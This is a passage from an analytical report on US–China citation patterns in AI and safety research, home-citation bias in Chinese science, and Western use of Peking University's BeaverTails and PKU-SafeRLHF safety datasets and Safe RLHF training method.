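Joint papers also make the comparison harder because they count for both countries. In 2019, 24% of both countries' top 5% of AI papers had authors in both the US and China. CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output*, an update that uses the top 10%, puts the joint share for 2021 at 28% of the American papers and about 17% of the Chinese ones. Both percentages count the same joint papers, so China must have had about 1.6 times as many highly cited AI papers as the US that year. Collaboration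 with Americans doesn't account for China's rise, much of which came from papers without foreign co-authors.

### How both sides can under-cite each other

Zhao and colleagues describe two communities that neglect each other, while Wu and colleagues describe citations that flow mainly from China to the US. These descriptions can both be right. In the NeurIPS sample, 34% of the references in Chinese papers were to American work, while 9% of the references in American papers were to Chinese work. Yet Chinese papers cited American work less than American papers (41%) or European papers did. American papers also cited Chinese work less than Chinese papers did (9% against 21%), and this gap is proportionally wider. European papers cited few Chinese papers too, so the neglect of Chinese work was not limited to Americans.

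The same reasoning reconciles Gallo's result with Wu's. Suppose a null model predicts 100 citations from China to the US and 100 from the US to China, and the real numbers are 80 and 30. Gallo and colleagues would record 110 citations where they expected 200, a large shortfall. Someone who measured each direction separately would find, from the same 110 citations, that China cites the US far more than the US cites China.

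Whether Chinese researchers under-cite American work depends on the baseline, even though the earlier finding was that every country over-cites it. A 34% share is low compared with the 60% of the NeurIPS sample that was American, but it would be high compared with the output of a country that wrote 20% of the world's AI papers. American papers attract many citations from everyone, so researchers almost anywhere seem to over-cite them relative to the number of papers. Gallo's null model accounts for this popularity by holding each country's citation total fixed. By that stricter standard, the US and China exchange fewer citations than expected, even though Chinese researchers cite a great deal of American work.

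There is strong evidence that citations flow unevenly, and fairly strong evidence that the two countries cite each other less than their shares of AI research would predict. The evidence is weaker on how much of this shortfall comes from the Chinese side.

### The missing table for safety papers

These citation patterns may have changed since the boom in language models. Zhao and Rungta's data end in 2021 and Wu's in 2022. Gallo and colleagues include citations from papers published up to 2023, but only to AI papers published by 2021. Chinese groups were still publishing few frontier safety papers in mid-2023, so these studies could include hardly any of that work.

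More recent evidence from NeurIPS concerns the use of models rather than citations. *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (The Deep View, 2026) reports that the magazine WIRED analysed more than 5,000 papers from the conference and found that about 3% were joint work between American and Chinese institutions. More than 100 papers from Chinese institutions relied on Llama, a family of models from the American company Meta, and more than 60 papers with American authors used Qwen, from China's Alibaba. Researchers in both countries use each other's models, but a team can run its experiments on Qwen without citing any Chinese safety research.

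Results for AI as a whole might not hold for safety, even if they were up to date. CSET sorted research into clusters of related papers and found that the US had a disproportionate share of the leading papers on AI ethics and safety. China's strengths included computer vision and the use of AI in surveillance and industry. If more of the important safety work is American, Chinese safety researchers would probably cite American work more than Chinese computer vision researchers do, even if both groups had the same attitude toward it.

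A table of references between safety papers is missing. It would need a row for each group of citing papers and a column for each group of cited papers, with the groups being papers with only Chinese addresses, only American addresses, both, other Western addresses, and addresses elsewhere. Joint papers need their own row and column because otherwise the same citation would count as both domestic and foreign. The table also needs a place for papers with no recorded country.

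The table would also need to compare each paper's citations with the safety papers on the same topic that were already available when it came out. Otherwise an American paper on interpretability would seem to neglect Chinese work, even though few Chinese teams study that topic. The invented figures below show how to read such a table for one topic and year. The rest of the papers and references belong to the other groups.

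| | Chinese papers | American papers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of earlier papers available to cite | 15% | 40% |
| Share of references in Chinese papers | 24% | 36% |
| Share of references in American papers | 9% | 52% |

In this example, Chinese researchers cite American work at 0.9 times the expected rate (36 ÷ 40), while American researchers cite Chinese work at only 0.6 times (9 ÷ 15). If the real table showed 0.9 in both directions, the imbalance in raw citations would mostly reflect the larger number of American papers.

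The table should exclude self-citations and give every citing paper equal weight, so that a survey with 400 references doesn't count ten times as much as an experiment with 40. A second version should adjust for how often everyone else cites each paper, as Gallo's null model does for whole countries. Each year should be counted separately because China's output of safety papers grew so quickly.

The result would still depend on the database and the counting rule. CSET compared its own figures for 2018 to 2022 with those of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that uses a different database, keyword searches and fractional counting. The US led in highly cited machine learning papers by CSET's figures, while China led by the institute's. A safety table should therefore report both full and fractional counts, and show frontier safety separately from ETO's much broader list.

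ETO already has most of the data such a table needs, because its corpus links references to papers and papers to countries. For the frontier part, someone would still have to match Concordia's collection of Chinese papers with American and European papers chosen by the same rules, and then check the addresses by hand.

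## How much of China's citation count comes from home

More than half of the citations to Chinese scientific papers come from researchers in China, a higher domestic share than in any other major country. If safety research follows the same pattern, most of the average Chinese safety paper's 35.5 citations could be domestic. Nobody seems to have published the domestic share for safety papers, so this estimate relies on the figure for Chinese science as a whole.

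*「科学技術指標 2024」を公表します* (2024), a press release from Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), gives the share of citations to each country's top-cited papers that come from the same country. For Chinese papers, this share rose from 40% in 2000–2002 to 62% in 2020–2022, while for American papers it fell from 34% to 24%. A separate NISTEP study of papers from 2021 to 2023 found shares of 67% for China and 23% for the United States, according to Science Japan's *Research paper status of major countries* (2025). In that study, 40% of China's top-cited papers got at least 80% of their citations from within China.

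Two recent studies disagree about what these rates mean. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger*, argue that China has by far the largest home bias of any country and that home citations exaggerate its rise in science. Deng and colleagues argue that China's home bias is shrinking and is no stronger than that of other large producers of research.

### A discount on home citations

Qiu and colleagues analyzed 202 million citations to 3.75 million articles published between 2000 and 2021 in 461 leading English-language journals. The citations came from papers of all kinds in Web of Science, a commercial index, and the study counted joint papers fractionally. Chinese articles got 57.2% of their citations from China, and American articles got 37.1% of theirs from the United States.

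To allow for the size of each country, Qiu and colleagues assume, as a baseline, that each country supplies citations in proportion to the number of papers it publishes. If Chinese researchers write 15% of the world's papers, they should supply about 15% of the citations to any country's papers, including China's. Home bias is whatever exceeds this baseline:

home bias = home citation rate − country's share of world publications

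China: 57.2% − 14.9% = 42.3 percentage points

United States: 37.1% − 21.2% = 15.9 percentage points

India and Iran have the next largest home biases, at 23.2 points each. China has the largest home bias in 18 of the 20 fields in the study. Iran's is larger in space science, and Brazil's is larger in pharmacology. China's home bias was already 28.5 points for articles published in 2000, and it has grown steadily since. The estimate barely changes when Qiu and colleagues adjust for the distance between capitals and the similarity of languages, so geography and language don't explain the bias.

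Qiu and colleagues then use the baseline to discount home citations. The discount factor is the expected number of home citations divided by the actual number, which for China is 14.9 / 57.2, or about 0.26. Each home citation to a Chinese article therefore counts as roughly a quarter of a citation, while foreign citations count in full. This table shows the adjustment for an average article. They report the unadjusted averages and China's adjusted average, and the other figures follow from theirs.

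| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per article | 39.7 | 71.4 |
| From abroad | 17.0 | 44.9 |
| From home | 22.7 | 26.5 |
| Discount factor | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Home citations after the discount | 5.9 | 15.1 |
| Adjusted citations per article | about 23 | about 60 |

China falls from 14th to 20th in citations per article and from second to fourth in total citations, behind the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. These counts don't adjust for article age, which puts China at a disadvantage because its articles are newer. Its share of the articles in these journals grew from 1.1% to 25.8% over the period.

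Deng and colleagues describe this adjustment as excluding home citations, but excluding them would reduce the count much more, leaving the average Chinese article with only its 17 foreign citations.

### Are home citations worth less?

The discount makes sense only if the extra home citations reflect something other than the usefulness of the work. Researchers might cite a colleague to please a reviewer, or cite a senior figure who influences promotions. Qiu and colleagues tested this indirectly with 74,216 articles by 751 leading chemists outside the United States. They used an algorithm to compare keywords, titles and abstracts and determine whether each citing article was on the same topic as the article it cited.

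Their estimates don't quite support their conclusion that in countries with a strong home bias, home citations are less likely than foreign ones to be on the same topic. In Denmark, which had the least home bias in the sample, a home citation was about 8 percentage points more likely than a foreign one to be on the same topic. In China it was still about 4 points more likely, although a separate estimate for China was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

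Chinese home citations are therefore on the same topic less often than one would expect from home citations elsewhere, but there is no sign they are less relevant than foreign citations to the same Chinese articles, so it is hard to justify counting each as a quarter of a citation while counting foreign ones in full. The test is also rough. A chemist who applies another group's measuring technique to a different material has good reason to cite that group, but the algorithm would probably mark the two articles as unrelated.

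### A reshuffled citation network

Deng and colleagues also use Web of Science, but they include more than 44 million articles and reviews from 1980 to 2025, with 1.8 billion citation links between them. They shuffle the links at random, as in Gallo's swapping model, but keep the number of references and citations fixed for every paper, not only for every country. They also keep the publication years fixed, so a reference from a 2022 paper to a 2018 paper can only move to another 2018 paper. They repeat the shuffle ten times and average the results.

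Suppose Chinese papers make 25% of all the references from 2022 papers to 2018 papers. After the shuffle, about 25% of the 2022 citations of China's 2018 papers will come from China. If the real figure is 60%, the observed-to-expected ratio is 60 / 25 = 2.4. A ratio of 1 would mean nationality made no difference.

Of the five countries that Deng and colleagues compare (China, the United States, India, the United Kingdom and Germany), China has the highest home citation rate, and it is still rising. The expected rate has risen faster, because Chinese researchers publish much more than they used to, so China's observed-to-expected ratio has fallen. The ratio is still above 1 in all five countries, but China's is comparatively low. The ratio for China's home reference rate has also fallen for about 15 years, while those of the other four countries have stayed stable. Deng and colleagues show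 these ratios only in charts, so the exact gaps between countries are unclear.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies find that more than half of the citations to Chinese papers come from within China, even though one covers articles in 461 top journals and the other covers the whole index. The raw data are therefore not the main reason the studies disagree.

The counting rule probably has little effect on the home citation rate either. Suppose a paper by one author in Beijing and one in Boston, with the Beijing author listed first, gets ten citations from Chinese papers and ten from American ones. China gets ten home citations and ten foreign ones under first-author counting, or five of each under fractional counting, so its home citation rate is 50% either way. The rules give different rates when the citing papers are also joint papers, but this could push the rate up or down.

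It matters much more whether researchers subtract the baseline or divide by it. This table does both with Qiu's figures.

| Country | Home citation rate | Share of world publications | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 57.2% | 14.9% | 42.3 points | 3.8 |
| United States | 37.1% | 21.2% | 15.9 points | 1.8 |
| India | 26.8% | 3.6% | 23.2 points | 7.4 |
| Iran | 24.8% | 1.6% | 23.2 points | 15.5 |

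China looks less exceptional when measured by the ratio instead of the difference. It has the largest difference, but its ratio is far below those of India and Iran, though still more than twice that of the United States.

Both measures depend on a country's size. The ratio can't exceed 4 for a country that publishes 25% of the world's papers, because its home citation rate can't exceed 100%, but it could in principle reach 100 for a country that publishes 1%. The difference tends to make large countries look more biased. If a country publishes 2% of the world's papers and its researchers cite home work at five times the expected rate, the difference is only 8 points. For a country that publishes 15%, the same ratio gives a difference of 60 points.

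A fairer comparison asks how much more likely a Chinese paper is than a foreign paper to cite a given Chinese article. In Qiu's data, Chinese papers are 14.9% of the total and supply 57.2% of the citations, while foreign papers are 85.1% of the total and supply 42.8%:

(57.2 / 14.9) ÷ (42.8 / 85.1) = 7.6

The same calculation gives 2.2 for the United States, about 10 for India and about 20 for Iran. This relative likelihood has no ceiling, so it works better for comparing countries of different sizes.

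### The effect of China's growth

The studies also treat time differently. Qiu's main figures compare citations with publication share, both measured over the whole period, which exaggerates the home bias of a fast-growing country.

Suppose a country with no home bias publishes 5 of the world's 100 papers in one decade and 60 of 200 in the next. Each paper gets ten citations, all from papers published in the same decade. The country's home citation rate is 5% in the first decade and 30% in the second. Most of its papers are from the second decade, so its rate for the whole period is 28%. But it published only 22% of all the papers, so subtracting that share from its home citation rate would give a home bias of 6 points that doesn't exist.

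Qiu and colleagues partly avoid this problem in a regression that uses separate publication shares for four periods and 20 fields. In the regression, China's home bias averages 30 points, compared with 3 or 4 for the average country. Every field and period gets equal weight, so 30 is not simply a corrected version of 42. But the result suggests that growth alone can't explain China's large home bias.

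NISTEP's release also gives each country's share of the world's papers in 2020–2022, which allows a rough comparison for papers from the same years. The last three columns are calculated from its figures.

| Country | Home citation rate of top-cited papers | Share of world's papers | Difference | Ratio | Relative likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 62% | 26.9% | 35 points | 2.3 | 4.4 |
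| United States | 24% | 15.0% | 9 points | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| India | 19% | 4.2% | 15 points | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Germany | 10% | 3.7% | 6 points | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Japan | 10% | 3.6% | 6 points | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| United Kingdom | 8% | 3.4% | 5 points | 2.4 | 2.5 |

China has by far the largest figure in the difference column, as Qiu and colleagues found, but in the ratio column it is below India, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, which fits Deng's results. On relative likelihood, China is below India but clearly above the other four. The figures for China are probably somewhat too high, because many of the citing papers came out after 2020–2022, and China's share of new papers had presumably risen by then.

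The disagreement about the trend has a similar explanation. China's home citation rate for top-cited papers was 40% in 2000–2002. If China published 5% of the world's papers then, the difference between the two figures was 35 points, the same as in 2020–2022, but their ratio has dropped from 8 to 2.3 and the relative likelihood from 12.7 to 4.4. The 5% is an assumption, but the relative likelihood would have fallen as long as China's early share was below 13%. China's share must have been below that, since it averaged 14.9% over the next two decades while growing very quickly.

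Deng and colleagues are therefore probably right that Chinese researchers' preference for Chinese work has weakened. Home citations have still become a larger share of China's total because there are so many more Chinese researchers. This high and rising home share matters more than the weakening preference for judging how much of China's citation count reflects use abroad.

### Favouritism at home or neglect abroad

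A country's home citation rate can also be high because foreign researchers cite its work too little. If foreign researchers had cited the Chinese articles in Qiu's sample twice as often, China's home citation rate would have been 40% instead of 57%, without any change in what Chinese researchers cite. The discount lowers China's count on the assumption that the whole excess comes from over-citation at home. If the excess comes from neglect abroad, a fair correction would raise the count.

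There is some evidence that American researchers neglect Chinese work. In the previous section's model of citations between cities, American researchers show almost no preference for Chinese work, while Chinese researchers strongly prefer American work. In *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants*, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2022) found that Chinese chemistry articles get half as many American citations as articles from other countries in the raw data.

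NISTEP also ranked papers by their citations from American papers alone. China's share of the top-cited papers was 12.3% in this ranking, compared with 31.8% when citations from all countries were counted. The American share rose from 17.4% to 48.9%. This ranking includes America's own home bias, so it is not a neutral test of quality.

The home reference rate helps to separate the two explanations because it doesn't depend on what foreign researchers cite. Deng and colleagues found that China's rate has risen above those of India, the United Kingdom and Germany, and is now close to that of the United States. So Chinese researchers cite their own country's work about as much as American researchers cite theirs, but China's home citation rate is far higher than that of the United States. Low uptake abroad is probably an important reason for the difference.

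### When home work is the right work to cite

Deng and colleagues point out that a high home citation rate need not be a bias. When a country leads a field, much of the best and most relevant work is its own, and researchers there should cite it. Their null model doesn't control for field, so a reference in a battery paper can swap places with one in a cancer paper. Some of the home bias they measure may therefore reflect the subjects each country studies.

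Qiu and colleagues control for field, but their categories are as broad as "chemistry" and "computer science". Researchers specialise much more narrowly. If Chinese groups write 70% of the papers on one type of battery, about 70% of the citations to a Chinese paper on that battery should come from China, even if nobody favours work from their own country.

This argument probably can't explain the most extreme cases. Without any home bias, a paper would get 80% of its citations from China only if Chinese groups wrote about 80% of the papers likely to cite it. That is plausible for some topics, but much less plausible for 40% of China's top-cited papers.

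These heavily home-cited papers are also common in some fields where China is not dominant. In *被引用数Top10％論文の指標としての特性とその位置づけの変化*, NISTEP researchers Murakami and Igami (2024) calculated the share of the world's top-cited papers that are Chinese and get at least 80% of their citations from home. The share is 23.1% in materials science, one of China's strongest fields, and 11.3% in computer science, but only 3.0% in clinical medicine. The differences fit the idea that home citations increase where China is strong, but they would also fit favouritism, which has more effect where more Chinese researchers can cite one another.

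Safety research could have similar specialities. Suppose Chinese groups wrote most of the papers on how chatbots respond to harmful requests in Chinese. A Beijing team studying this topic would mostly cite papers by Chinese groups, and so should a London team. A test for bias in the Beijing team would have to compare its reference list with the London team's, because both teams would look biased when compared with AI safety papers as a whole.

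### Why neither correction fits safety papers

Both studies rely on journals, but much AI safety work appears at conferences or as preprints. Qiu and colleagues exclude conference papers from the articles whose citations they count. Only 14 of their 461 journals are in computer science, and these supply less than 2% of the articles. Deng and colleagues use only articles and reviews. A safety paper that appeared at NeurIPS or only on arXiv would therefore be missing from both samples. CRDS, a Japanese research strategy centre, notes that Scopus, another commercial index, covers more conference papers than Web of Science.

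Qiu's discount may not fit ETO's averages. If it did, each country's average would be multiplied by one minus its home bias. China's 35.5 citations per safety paper would become 20.5 (35.5 × 0.577), and the American 48.1 would become about 40. China's average would go from a quarter below the American average to half below it.

But these numbers are based on the assumption that safety papers have the same home bias as chemistry, medicine and engineering papers in elite journals. Suppose instead that Chinese researchers write 15% of the papers that might cite safety work. The adjusted average is then about 30 if 30% of the citations to Chinese safety papers come from China, and below 20 if 60% do.

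Evidence from AI research is mixed. Between 2000 and 2019, Chinese AI papers of all kinds got at least half of their citations from within China, and the most-cited ones got 65%, similar to the rates in journals. At NeurIPS, however, Chinese authors cited more American work than Chinese work. Safety researchers often publish at the same conferences as other machine learning researchers, so those in China may cite domestic work less than the journal data suggest.

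Deng's ratio can't be applied to safety research either, because it measures all of Chinese science together. A ratio for safety papers would also need a separate baseline for each year, because China's output of them has grown so quickly.

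## Western and international use of Chinese safety datasets, methods and findings

Western companies use Chinese safety research, and the best-documented case is BeaverTails, a dataset from Peking University. Microsoft used it to train its Phi-3 models to avoid harmful answers, Roblox used it to train a content filter, and IBM and ServiceNow tested their filters on it. There is much less evidence of Chinese work in the safety tests that developers of leading chatbots publish.

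### Where BeaverTails came from

BeaverTails is a preference dataset, a collection of pairs of model answers in which people have marked the better one. Developers use such datasets to train models towards the behaviour they want. In *BeaverTails* (2023), Ji, Liu and colleagues describe starting with more than 28,000 red-team prompts, which are questions meant to provoke a chatbot into a harmful answer. They took the prompts from a dataset published by Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, and from a Tsinghua University study of Chinese language models. They kept only the opening question of each conversation and added context to questions that were too short to make sense.

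BeaverTails reused questions from Anthropic and Tsinghua but not the answers to them. Alpaca-7B, a small model based on LLaMA from the American company Meta, wrote several new answers to each question, and more than 70 paid annotators in China judged them. It is unclear how many of the questions came from Anthropic and how many from Tsinghua.

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of Anthropic's data, describes BeaverTails as a dataset created from Anthropic's. That is fair for many of the questions, but the labels, which are what most later users need, are new. Such borrowing is also normal. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyPrompts*, reviewed 144 open safety datasets and found that 34 of the 59 published in 2024 took some or all of their entries from older ones.

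### Separate marks for helpfulness and harmlessness

In the first of two stages, the annotators checked each question and answer against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime, and labelled the pair safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They judged the question and answer together, so a harmful question can be part of a safe pair, for example when someone asks how to steal from a shop and the model replies that theft is illegal.

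They then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. The helpfulness ranking ignored law and morality, so a detailed recipe for methamphetamine would rank high for helpfulness but low for harmlessness. A flat refusal would rank low for helpfulness and high for harmlessness. In the harmlessness ranking, every safe answer had to come above every unsafe one.

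For the first two weeks, annotators judged safety and ranked the answers in a single step, and they disagreed with the researchers so often that much of the ranking data was unusable. The team then split the task into two steps, which raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%.

In the larger release of BeaverTails, the rankings are much less reliable than the safety labels. Annotators agreed on 82% of safety labels but on only 62% of helpfulness comparisons and 61% of harmlessness comparisons. Two people guessing at random would agree on about half of the comparisons.

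Peking University later released a second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, on the same plan.

| | BeaverTails-30k | BeaverTails-330k | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 7,774 | 16,851 | 44,600 |
| Labelled question–answer pairs | 30,207 | 333,963 | 265,000 |
| Comparisons between answers | 30,144 | 361,903 | 166,800 |
| Harm categories | 14 | 14 | 19 |

BeaverTails contains 99,734 different question-answer pairs. The figure of 333,963 overstates its size because it counts every annotator's judgement separately, and an average of 3.3 annotators judged each pair.

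### How Safe RLHF trains a model

Most chatbot developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn higher rewards. A single reward has to cover both helpfulness and safety, which often conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023), from the same Peking University group, replaced the single reward with separate scores for helpfulness and safety.

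The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. It gives each answer a number *R*, and the difference between two numbers predicts which answer people will find more helpful:

probability that people prefer answer A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

If A's reward is 2 points higher than B's, the model predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time.

The cost model gives each answer a second number, *C*, which is higher for more harmful answers. It learns from the harmlessness rankings in the same way, but a ranking shows only which of two answers is worse, and both might be harmless. Training therefore also uses the safe and unsafe labels, pushing the cost of unsafe answers above zero and the cost of safe ones below it, so that zero marks the limit of what is acceptable.

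The chatbot's training then has a goal and a constraint:

maximise average *R*, while keeping average *C* + *d* ≤ 0

The developer can raise *d* to make the constraint stricter. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but this is hard to guarantee in training, so they constrain the average. As a result, a model can meet the constraint with *d* at zero even when one answer in ten is harmful. For example, if nine answers each have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 5, the average is −0.4.

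To enforce the constraint, the training program scores each answer as *R* − λ*C*, where *R* is the answer's reward, *C* is its cost, and λ (lambda) is a penalty that rises while the average cost is too high and falls once the model is within the limit. If a full answer to a risky question has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and a more careful answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1, the careful answer scores higher once λ exceeds 2/3.

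| Penalty λ | Score of the full answer | Score of the careful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 1 + 2 = 3 |

The model learns to give the full answer when the penalty is lower and to be careful when it is higher. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high values improved one quality but worsened the other, and none of the seven did as well as the moving penalty.

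Three rounds of this training reduced Alpaca-7B's share of harmful answers on the researchers' test questions from 53% to 2.5%. Human judges also found the final model more helpful than the original. Its Elo rating, a score based on head-to-head comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, the new model would win about 89% of comparisons with the old one on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

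These are large gains, but Alpaca-7B was easy to improve because it gave harmful answers to more than half of the test questions. The team also wrote many of those questions itself, and the method covered only single questions, not longer conversations.

### Does the Chinese data add anything to Anthropic's?

In the BeaverTails paper, Ji and colleagues compared models trained in different ways with the original Alpaca-7B. GPT-4 judged which model gave the better answer. The table shows how often each trained model won.

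| Training method | Data | Wins for helpfulness | Wins for harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Peking University's, with two separate rankings | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| RLHF with a single reward | Peking University's, with one combined ranking | 65.1% | 68.6% |
| RLHF with a single reward | Anthropic's | 64.9% | 66.2% |

Ji and colleagues conclude from the first and last rows that BeaverTails is a meaningful extension of earlier data, but those rows differ in both method and data. In the last two rows, which use the same kind of training, the Chinese data does only slightly better than Anthropic's. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the Peking group's own idea of ranking helpfulness and harmlessness separately and training on both, rather than from the new answers and annotators.

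*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) relied less on Anthropic's data. A version of Meta's Llama 3 wrote 64% of the questions and another model, WizardLM-30B-Uncensored, wrote 14%, so at most 22% can have come directly from older collections. Three models based on Llama wrote the answers, and at least 28 annotators labelled them with help from AI. They also graded harm as minor, moderate or severe, on a scale that drew on Anthropic's policy for managing the risks of its models.

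PKU-SafeRLHF worked better than the older BeaverTails dataset on newer models. After Safe RLHF training on BeaverTails, a model based on Llama 2 beat the version without this training on harmlessness 64% of the time, compared with 94% when PKU-SafeRLHF was used. One possible reason is that every answer in BeaverTails came from a model based on the original LLaMA, whose mistakes may differ from those of later models.

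### Western companies that train on BeaverTails

Microsoft's Phi-3 models are the clearest case of a Western developer using Chinese safety data in a released model. *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) cites two outside preference datasets for the models' safety training, one from Anthropic and the Chinese dataset BeaverTails. Microsoft modified both and added several datasets of its own. It used the combined data to train Phi-3-mini first, then three larger models in the family.

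Phi-3-mini's rate of harmful answers fell a great deal after safety training, but it is impossible to tell how much of this was due to BeaverTails. Microsoft's red team also attacked the model repeatedly, and the company created more training data to fix the weaknesses the team found. Two later Microsoft papers, *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) and *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), also list BeaverTails in their references.

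Roblox, an American gaming company, used BeaverTails to train a guard model, which classifies prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) lists 99,481 training examples from BeaverTails, almost exactly the number of unique pairs in the dataset. Roblox also tested the finished model on BeaverTails. A good score there is partly a sign that the model has learned the Peking annotators' habits, so results on other datasets are better evidence of how well it works.

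BeaverTails is also the main source of training data for the guard model in *ThinkGuard* (2025). *ThinkGuard* uses other language models to write a critique explaining each BeaverTails label, then trains the guard model to produce both a critique and a verdict.

Companies that train on BeaverTails also adopt its annotators' standards. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators had similar cultural backgrounds, which may have narrowed the range of preferences in the data. The annotation instructions list the Chinese government and the US president among the controversial topics on which a safe answer stays neutral. They also list encouraging users to take part in demonstrations under violence and incitement. An American company might well classify advice on joining a lawful protest as harmless. Such cases may be rare, and Microsoft did modify the data, but a developer who used the labels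 unchanged would train a model to treat some of these answers as unsafe.

The licence may also limit commercial use. BeaverTails' licence forbids it, which is true of only 15 of the 144 datasets in Röttger's review. The most common licence, the MIT licence, allows almost any use and covers Anthropic's red-team data.

### Western guard models tested on BeaverTails

Developers test models on BeaverTails more often than they train on it, though testing is a weaker form of use. The developer runs the guard model on the dataset's questions and answers and checks how often its classifications match the human labels.

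IBM tested its guard model on 3,021 examples from BeaverTails and 1,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF, both Peking University datasets, to measure how well it recognises harmful answers (*Granite Guardian*, 2024). ServiceNow, an American software company, also used both datasets as tests in *AprielGuard* (2025).

These datasets are popular partly because developers want to compare their results with earlier ones. *WildGuard* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, cites BeaverTails and other Chinese safety datasets. *GLiGuard* (2026) follows WildGuard's procedure for reporting results, and two of its four tests of harmful answers are the Peking datasets. Once developers have published scores for a few well-known guard models on a dataset, others have a reason to test new models on it, wherever it came from.

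This habit can also keep an old dataset in use. All the answers in BeaverTails come from Alpaca-7B, a weak model by today's standards. A guard model that recognises Alpaca's harmful answers may do worse with the longer and subtler answers of current models. Annotators also disagreed on about 18% of the labels, so some of a guard model's errors on the test may be cases on which reasonable people differ.

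### Other experiments with the data

Researchers have also used BeaverTails for purposes that its creators did not plan. *Representation Noising* (2024) is about protecting models whose weights anyone can download, which an attacker can retrain on harmful examples until they no longer refuse dangerous requests. To simulate this attack, the researchers took unsafe answers to unsafe questions from BeaverTails. They had a Llama 2 chatbot write refusals to the same questions, and used both sets of answers to build their defence. This was a way to study a risk that Ji and colleagues had warned about, that somebody could use the dataset to train a harmful model.

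Some research also studies the labels themselves. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) examines how annotators decide what is safe, and draws 483 concepts from BeaverTails, ranging from coercion and drug misuse to pet care.

Three other papers use the data in more routine ways:

- *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) uses the smaller BeaverTails release, with about 3,000 examples for testing.
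- *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) first trains some models on BeaverTails answers, and later scores their output with the Peking group's reward and cost models.
- *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) includes both Peking datasets in work on a model that can apply different safety policies.

Some of these teams may include researchers in China, so their papers are weaker evidence of foreign use than the Microsoft, Roblox, IBM and ServiceNow examples.

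*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* makes unusually deep use of the Peking models. It uses them for scoring, so its results depend on how they rate helpfulness and harm. The researchers changed one part of the original evaluation, replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5.1 as a judge.

### Counting use by citations and downloads

Citation counts for any one of the Peking papers understate how many people use the group's data, because users of PKU-SafeRLHF don't all cite the same paper. *Granite Guardian* cites the Safe RLHF paper for the dataset, while *GLiGuard* cites a later paper by Ji and colleagues. The dataset also exists in several versions. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* describes it as 30,000 conversations, compared with the 265,000 labelled pairs in the 2024 paper.

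The download count for PKU-SafeRLHF is a poor measure of how many people abroad use the dataset. The Peking group's Hugging Face page, PKU-Alignment, lists 157,000 downloads but does not give a date or say what period they cover. Other versions of the same dataset have between 21 and 705 downloads. The difference suggests that automatic programs, which may fetch the main version each time they run, account for many of the 157,000. The count also includes downloads from within China.

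### Later work on Safe RLHF

Several papers build on the Safe RLHF training method and propose fixes for its weaknesses, mostly mathematical ones.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds directly on Safe RLHF. It keeps the separate reward and cost models, but notes that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet its safety limit. A model might meet the limit on the training questions by luck and break it on new ones. The new method is meant to make this unlikely and to let the developer state how unlikely it is.

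*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) addresses two other limits of Safe RLHF. Safe RLHF had worked in experiments, but nobody had proved that this kind of training would reach the best solution. It also treated each exchange as a single episode, although people often continue a conversation. The paper presents two algorithms that allow interactions of any length and need no separate reward model, and it proves how quickly they approach the best solution.

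*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends these proofs. Such algorithms learn from feedback by trying slightly altered versions of the model, and an altered version might give harmful answers even if the final model is safe. With high probability, the new algorithm keeps every version it tries within the safety limits.

Since the original experiment with Alpaca-7B, researchers have continued to use Safe RLHF's idea of treating safety as a constraint and have made it more rigorous. But their papers are mainly theoretical, and none shows that a Western company has used Safe RLHF to train a commercial chatbot. Microsoft's use of BeaverTails doesn't show this either, because a developer can train on the preference data without using Safe RLHF.

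### The safety tests that leading developers report

Röttger and colleagues also looked at which open safety datasets developers use to test their models. They read what developers had published about the 50 highest-ranked models on a popular chatbot leaderboard in July 2024, which came from 29 releases. Only 16 of the 29 releases reported any measured safety results, and 13 reported results on an open dataset. The five most used datasets were all Western.

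| Dataset | What it tests | Releases that reported results |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Repeating common falsehoods | 8 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 6 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | Harmful requests | 3 |
| ToxiGen | Toxic text | 3 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Toxic text | 3 |

Developers used 14 open datasets, six of them in only one release each. Any Chinese dataset among the nine outside the top five appeared in at most three of the 29 releases. Chinese datasets therefore played at most a very small part in the published safety tests of leading models in mid-2024.

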